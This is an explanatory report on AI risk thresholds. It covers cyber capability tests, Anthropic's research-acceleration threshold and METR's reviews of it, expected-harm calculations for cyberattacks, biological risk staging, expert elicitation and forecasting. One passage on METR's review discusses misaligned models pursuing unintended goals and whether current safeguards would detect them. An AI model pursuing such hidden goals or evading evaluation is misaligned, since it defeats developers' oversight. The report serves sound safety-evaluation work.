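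Because OpenAI needs proof of safety, these shortcomings matter much less than they would if it needed proof of danger. When a model wins every time, no one can rule out that it would also succeed against somewhat better defences. The result would have been harder to interpret if both models had failed, because OpenAI would still have had to ask whether the testers had given the models the right tools and enough time.

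The institute tested the models with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so it measured the models' abilities rather than what a customer could get them to do. Under the 2025 framework, a Critical rating stops further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November, so the strength of OpenAI's safeguards now matters more than further testing of the model's abilities.

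### Anthropic's forecast of faster research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research applies if the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress. By November 2026, it was hard to say whether the pace had already doubled.

Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's progress, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less definite. That version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also described a true figure above two as plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read both versions and calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes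 that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR then made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the estimate as about twice the earlier pace, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. The geometric midpoint of that range is about 1.97, which implies a chance of about one half that the true figure exceeds 2. A company that had to rule out a doubling could not have done so.

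On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, though with uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The announcement doesn't contradict that judgment, because it was based on a trend rather than on any single model.

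Acting on a forecast lets a company respond earlier, because benchmarks measure a model only after the research behind it is finished. A company that waits for several models to confirm a faster trend will learn of it late. Anthropic admitted in the same series of filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. If the pace has doubled, each month of delay also allows twice as much progress as before.

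The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company says the information could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI would add to the danger the threshold is meant to catch. But the redactions also mean the public has to trust METR's summary.

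Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view and had not seen the redacted material, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress alone. If so, the company reached the right verdict but relied on a weaker reason than it needed to. METR's own estimate varies so much that it would be unfair to conclude Anthropic was hiding the truth. But the episode supports METR's complaint that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two" in the August report.

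Some of the uncertainty comes from the definition. Anthropic rewrote this threshold in February, clarified it in April and revised it again on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers. It acknowledges that the idea has been hard to make measurable. A company that announces a crossing in a securities filing also has a legal reason not to mislead investors, so the announcement is only modest evidence that version 3.0's milder consequences made Anthropic more willing to admit one.

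Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy calls for ambitious security projects, records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of the models' goals, and outside review of the risk reports. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company went beyond these requirements and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic had said in April that it remained free to do this even where the policy did not require it.

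A pause in releases limits misuse by customers. It does less to limit automated research, because the models that speed up Anthropic's work are the ones it uses itself. Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. The essay instead proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a limit would need a number, and its enforcers would have the same difficulty telling 1.97 from 2.

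### What METR made of Anthropic's evidence

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026, and has repeatedly accepted the conclusion while criticising the argument. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automating research. The claim relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could automate all of it.

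METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had shown that the model couldn't do research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported otherwise. Anthropic was expected to correct the public version along the lines METR suggested.

The August report claimed that the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, was also low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not sure its methods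 would have revealed a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, which counts in its favour, though an evaluator should not have to depend on a developer's restraint.

METR's best guess was that the models were safe enough, but it also thought that Anthropic had not shown this. A single verdict of "low risk" would not distinguish between these two judgements. Someone deciding by best guess would release the models, while someone following the rule that Anthropic applied to biological weapons in 2025 would ask whether the evidence ruled out the danger. METR thought that the evidence on misalignment did not.

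For now, the case for safety depends heavily on what the models can't do. Each more capable model weakens that case, so the company will need evidence about its safeguards and its models' goals. METR found that part of the argument the least convincing.

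## Can a capability threshold be derived from a limit on expected harm?

A company could derive a capability threshold by deciding how much harm it is willing to risk and working backwards to the level of ability that would cause it. Companies have mostly chosen thresholds by describing an ability that sounds dangerous. In the method Koessler and colleagues described in 2024, a company or regulator sets a risk limit, then estimates how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, including how many people would try to misuse the model and how often they would succeed. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the expected harm exceeds the limit.

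A company using this method has to consider how likely a harm is. Koessler and colleagues thought companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe, which can make a threshold too strict if attackers can't get hold of the model or defences are improving. The method also lets a company compare different dangers on one scale. Without it, a company might hold back a model over a small risk of cyberattacks while accepting a much larger risk of biological attacks.

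### Working backwards from a limit

Suppose a new model would lead criminals to attempt 5,000 extra ransomware attacks on large companies each year, locking the victims' files and demanding payment. If each successful attack costs $4 million, the expected harm is

5,000 × success probability × $4 million = $20 billion × success probability.

With a limit of $1 billion a year, the success probability has to stay below 5 percent. If a test could measure that probability, the capability threshold would be a 5 percent success rate on the test. A company could show with 95 percent confidence that its model was below the threshold if the model failed the test 59 times in a row.

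A company could still release a more capable model if safeguards kept most attackers from using it. Campos and colleagues proposed a framework in 2025 that pairs each level of a risk indicator, such as a test score, with the safeguards it requires. Ziosi and colleagues say the framework adapts established practice in nuclear power and aviation. In the ransomware example, a model that succeeded 20 percent of the time would need safeguards that cut attackers' use of it to a quarter of what it would be without them. At a 60 percent success rate, the safeguards would have to cut that use to about 8 percent.

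Somebody has to choose the limit, and other industries offer little guidance. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI company that divided cyberattacks into ten kinds and allowed $1 billion of harm from each would in effect have a limit of $10 billion for cyberattacks as a whole.

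### The expected-harm model for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues applied this approach to cyberattacks in July 2026. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success. The harm due to AI is this product with AI minus the same product without it.

One calculation starts from the estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, and divides this among ten kinds of attack. For example, it assumes 80 million attempts a year to steal login details, of which 10 percent succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, or $80 billion in total. It then assumes that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add 16 million attempts, of which 12 percent would succeed, adding $19.2 billion to the annual cost.

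| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of login details | $80 billion | 16 million | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | $40 billion | 3 million | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | $85 billion | 300,000 | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, small firms | $55 billion | 50,000 | 30% | $8.25 billion |
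| Ransomware, large firms | $100 billion | 5,000 | 60% | $12 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | $50 billion | 2,500 | 60% | $6 billion |
| Four more sophisticated kinds | $90 billion | about 160 | 1% or less | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

The 60 percent comes from a test on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. At GPT-5.5's success rate, the extra harm would be $55.9 billion.

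To keep the harm from a model like Mythos Preview under $1 billion a year, its developer would have to limit attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5 percent (1/67.9) of what public access would allow. Anterola and colleagues take the $1 billion figure from Californian law, which applies it to a single incident. Their harm estimate is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes, so an estimate above $1 billion doesn't mean that a catastrophe as the law defines it is likely.

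The result also depends on the baseline against which harm is measured. Anterola and colleagues use a world without AI. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies instead subtract the harm that competitors' models will cause anyway, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

### Which inputs are measured?

The range completions were measured, and the $500 billion is an outside estimate based on crime surveys and security spending. Almost everything else is a prior that Anterola and colleagues chose, as they state. This includes the division into ten kinds of attack, the number of extra attempts, the success rates for simpler attacks and the effect of safeguards.

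Even the 60 percent measures success on a test network, not against real companies. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate of this kind of attack by multiplying the probabilities of seven steps, from getting into the network to profiting from the attack:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084.

That is 8.4 percent, a seventh of the figure from the range. They leave the disagreement unresolved and use the higher number.

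The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Extra harm a year | Exposure that keeps it under $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion a year | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |
| Half as many extra attempts | $34 billion | 2.9% |
| AI also helps existing attackers | $164 billion | 0.6% |
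| AI defences prevent half the harm from simpler attacks | $43.1 billion | 2.3% |
| The model never completes the range | $49.9 billion | 2.0% |
| The model always completes the range | $79.9 billion | 1.3% |

The calculation counts only attempts that would not have happened without AI, so the fifth row covers existing attackers. If those in the first six categories reached the same success rates as the new attackers, the harm would more than double.

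The last two rows show a more basic problem. A model that failed every run on the range would still cause $49.9 billion of extra harm, because the estimates for simpler attacks don't depend on the range. No score on the range could bring the total below $1 billion, so the calculation can't convert that limit into a capability threshold. To derive one, Anterola and colleagues would need to measure how much models help with fraud and simple malware, which account for most of the harm.

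The $1 billion limit is also only 0.2 percent of the estimated cost of cybercrime, which is itself uncertain by a factor of ten. If a release caused $1 billion of extra crime, nobody could detect it in the yearly totals.

The conclusion about public access holds under every change in the table, but the one about restricted access is much weaker. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a service limited to vetted customers would cause $0.32 billion of extra harm, which is under the limit. But they assume, for example, that vetting would reduce the harm from the least skilled attackers by 99.9 percent. If attackers as a whole got just over three times as much use out of the service as assumed, the extra harm would exceed the limit.

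### A trigger that doesn't depend on the harm estimate

Anterola and colleagues still propose a capability threshold, but they justify it with the range results, not the dollar figures. Their lowest proposed trigger requires stronger safeguards if the lower end of the exact confidence interval for a model's completion rate is above zero. GPT-5.5's 2 completions in 10 give an interval of about 3 to 56 percent, so the model meets the trigger.

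A single lucky run can still decide the matter, even though the lower bound is meant to prevent this. One completion proves that the rate isn't zero, so it puts the lower bound above zero. If the rule instead required the lower bound to exceed 5 percent, a model would need 3 completions in 10, which Mythos Preview achieved and GPT-5.5 did not.

Failing to meet the trigger is also weak evidence of safety. Anterola and colleagues list models with no completions in ten runs as having a success rate below 5 percent, but the true rate could be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence, using the exact calculation that the rule of three approximates. A larger computing budget also raises the success rate. They therefore fix the budget at 100 million tokens and want companies to set the number of runs in advance.

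Both models met this trigger in April 2026. Newer models, such as the two GPT-6 models that OpenAI rated Critical, have far exceeded it, so it no longer distinguishes between the leading models. Anterola and colleagues propose higher triggers for finding software flaws without help and for breaking into well-defended targets, but they don't say what scores would meet them.

### Why there is no number for biology

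For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but assign no values to it, because there are too few past attacks to estimate them from and no test can provide them instead. They divide an attack into six stages, from the idea to evading detection. Existing tests mostly cover the early stages, and models already do well on them. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52 percent and experts about 22 percent. No test measures how much a model helps with delivering a weapon.

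They take some reassurance from the later stages, where an attacker needs materials and laboratory skill. If those stages almost always fail, the overall chance of success stays low even with help with planning. But doubling the chance of success at any one stage still doubles the overall chance. Help with planning stops mattering only when planning is already nearly certain to succeed. Treating each stage as a single obstacle can also understate the risk. If an attacker has three independent ways to obtain a pathogen, each with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27 percent.

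Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer would run thousands of simulations using values from the experts' ranges. The threshold would be met if, for example, in at least a tenth of the simulations, AI doubled the attack's chance of success, mainly by helping with the hardest stages.

How much expected harm a doubling of risk adds depends on the base rate. Suppose an attack would kill a million people. If its yearly probability is 1 in 10,000, doubling it adds 100 expected deaths a year. If the probability is 1 in 10 million, doubling it adds one expected death every ten years. A threshold based on the ratio treats these cases alike, but a limit on expected harm would not.

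For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues base their threshold on the speed of progress instead of expected harm. The threshold is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They calculate that Mythos Preview's score on a combined index of benchmarks implied progress at about 2.7 times the trend at Anthropic, which is below the threshold.

### Asking experts for probabilities

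When there are no records to count, analysts ask experts for estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) mentions three established methods for doing this. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers already know. In the IDEA method, experts make private estimates, discuss their reasons, and estimate again in private before the organisers average the results. In the SHELF method, experts are asked to agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion.

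How analysts combine experts' answers can matter as much as the answers. Suppose three experts put the chance that an attack succeeds at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The ordinary average is 3.4 percent, while the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is 0.2 percent. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the ordinary average is the correct one for calculating expected harm. The highest estimate dominates that average, as it does with a prior over base rates.

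Analysts also have to decide how quickly data should override an expert's estimate. Jackson and colleagues describe one approach, which treats the expert's confidence as a number of imaginary observations. An estimate of 2 percent might count as 1 success in 50 attempts. If 50 real attempts then produce 5 successes, the combined estimate is 6 in 100, or 6 percent. If the expert were more confident, the estimate might count as 10 successes in 500, and the same data would raise it only to 2.7 percent.

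Experts can use an AI model's test scores to estimate how much it would help an attacker at each step. Analysts turn these estimates into ranges, draw a value from each range and multiply the values. They repeat this thousands of times to get a range for the overall risk. Anterola and colleagues have not yet done this for cyberattacks, so their $67.9 billion figure is a single value.

How wide the final range is depends on whether the errors are related. Suppose there are five steps, each with an estimated success rate of 10 percent, so the overall estimate is 1 in 100,000. Each step's estimate could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the overall estimate is likely to be within a factor of about 12 of the true value. If all five are wrong in the same direction, it could be off by a factor of 243. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026),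 in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that most current risk models assume independence. They doubt this is justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

### How a Bayesian network carries uncertainty

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which affect which. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities pointing to it. When new evidence arrives, software uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities throughout the diagram.

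Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a new model can carry out a cyberattack alone. If it can, the chance of a major attack in the next year is 20 percent, and otherwise it is 5 percent. The overall chance is

0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.095,

or 9.5 percent. The model then passes a test that 90 percent of models with this ability pass, along with 20 percent of those without it. The chance that it has the ability rises to 66 percent, and the chance of a major attack rises to about 15 percent. If the company's risk limit was 10 percent, the test result has taken it over the limit.

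The network can show a company which uncertainty to reduce first. It can also represent dependence between attacks, which Anterola and colleagues' table leaves out. For example, criminals often use stolen login details to install ransomware, so preventing the theft may also prevent the ransomware attack. Engineers already use such networks for rare accidents such as ship collisions and cascading failures in chemical plants.

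Large networks require more probabilities than anyone can estimate well. If ten yes-or-no factors affect a single outcome, the table for that outcome needs 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. And some of the data are biased, because security companies have a reason to exaggerate threats that their products address.

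### How accurate are forecasts about AI risk?

Good general forecasters can sometimes match specialists, but participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* doubted that they could do so on technical questions about AI. Estimating how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack requires knowledge of both AI and cybersecurity, and few people have both. ForecastBench, which the paper discusses, compares the accuracy of people and AI systems, but not on the specialised questions that risk models depend on.

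A good record of forecasting ordinary events would not show that a forecaster's estimates for rare disasters are accurate either. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1 percent chance, and none happens. That outcome has a 37 percent chance if the forecasts are right and a 90 percent chance if they are ten times too high. Even a hundred such forecasts are therefore weak evidence about whether the forecaster exaggerates.

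Some researchers ask language models to play the part of experts because this is cheap and fast. The models' estimates can correlate strongly with those of human experts without being accurate, since estimates that were always ten times too low could still correlate perfectly. Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also somewhat circular, especially if a model might be biased toward understating the danger.

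Analysts can check parts of a forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe, for example by comparing the predicted success rate of a single attack step with the result of a controlled trial, but they can't check the whole forecast against outcomes. They can also vary the inputs and see whether the conclusion changes. A conclusion that hardly changes may still be wrong if the model has left something out.

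### The dispute over false precision

Some participants at the workshop argued that when data are poor, adding detail to these models may create a false sense of accuracy. In the cyberattack model, for example, Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the total is no evidence that the individual figures are right.

Supporters reply that a company accepts some level of risk even if it never states a number. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make this decision implicitly when they release a model. If the company publishes its inputs, outsiders can at least see that the conclusion about restricted access depends on a guess about vetting. Two risk models may also give different estimates of total harm but show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, and that may be all a company needs to decide what to build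 first.

Scenarios that nobody has imagined are harder to deal with. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) worry about the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than what has already happened. They take inspiration from an exercise in which the American government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, a kind of attack that had never happened. The scenario included the street corner and the wind direction.

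Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this regularly for AI. One group would write detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate group with experience in insurance would estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would cause. The organisers would then publish the results. Keeping the groups separate is sensible, because people who have worked hard on a story may come to find it plausible. Detail can still mislead the second group. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, since more things have to happen.

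This would shorten the list of unimagined disasters, but it couldn't show how many remain. The organisers also couldn't simply add up the probabilities, because two stories may describe overlapping events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that many current estimates are lower bounds, since they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. If so, an estimate above the limit is a good reason to act, but one below it isn't enough to call a model safe. The cyberattack estimate can't be treated as a lower bound, because it leaves out AI's help to defenders, which raises the estimate. It also assumes that the number of criminals limits the number of attacks, which may lower it.

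The third objection is that companies will choose numbers that justify a release. Small changes would be enough. In the seven-step calculation, lowering each probability by a tenth (from 60 to 54 percent, for example) reduces the overall success rate from 8.4 to 4 percent, which would bring the model below the 5 percent threshold in the simple ransomware example. Each change would be easy to defend because the estimates are so uncertain.

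Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the total risk estimate. A regulator could also make its own estimates. They still conclude that risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release on their own. Exceeding a risk limit could instead oblige a company to tell its board or regulator, or to pay for outside tests. This seems the right way to use a model like the one for cyberattacks, whose inputs are mostly guesses.

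Auditors could replace some of those guesses with measurements. If vetting customers were the only safeguard, an auditor could send 200 people to apply for access under false pretences. If the company rejected all of them, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that it admits no more than about 1.5 percent of such applicants. Criminals can also apply repeatedly or steal a customer's account, so the auditor would have to test those routes too.
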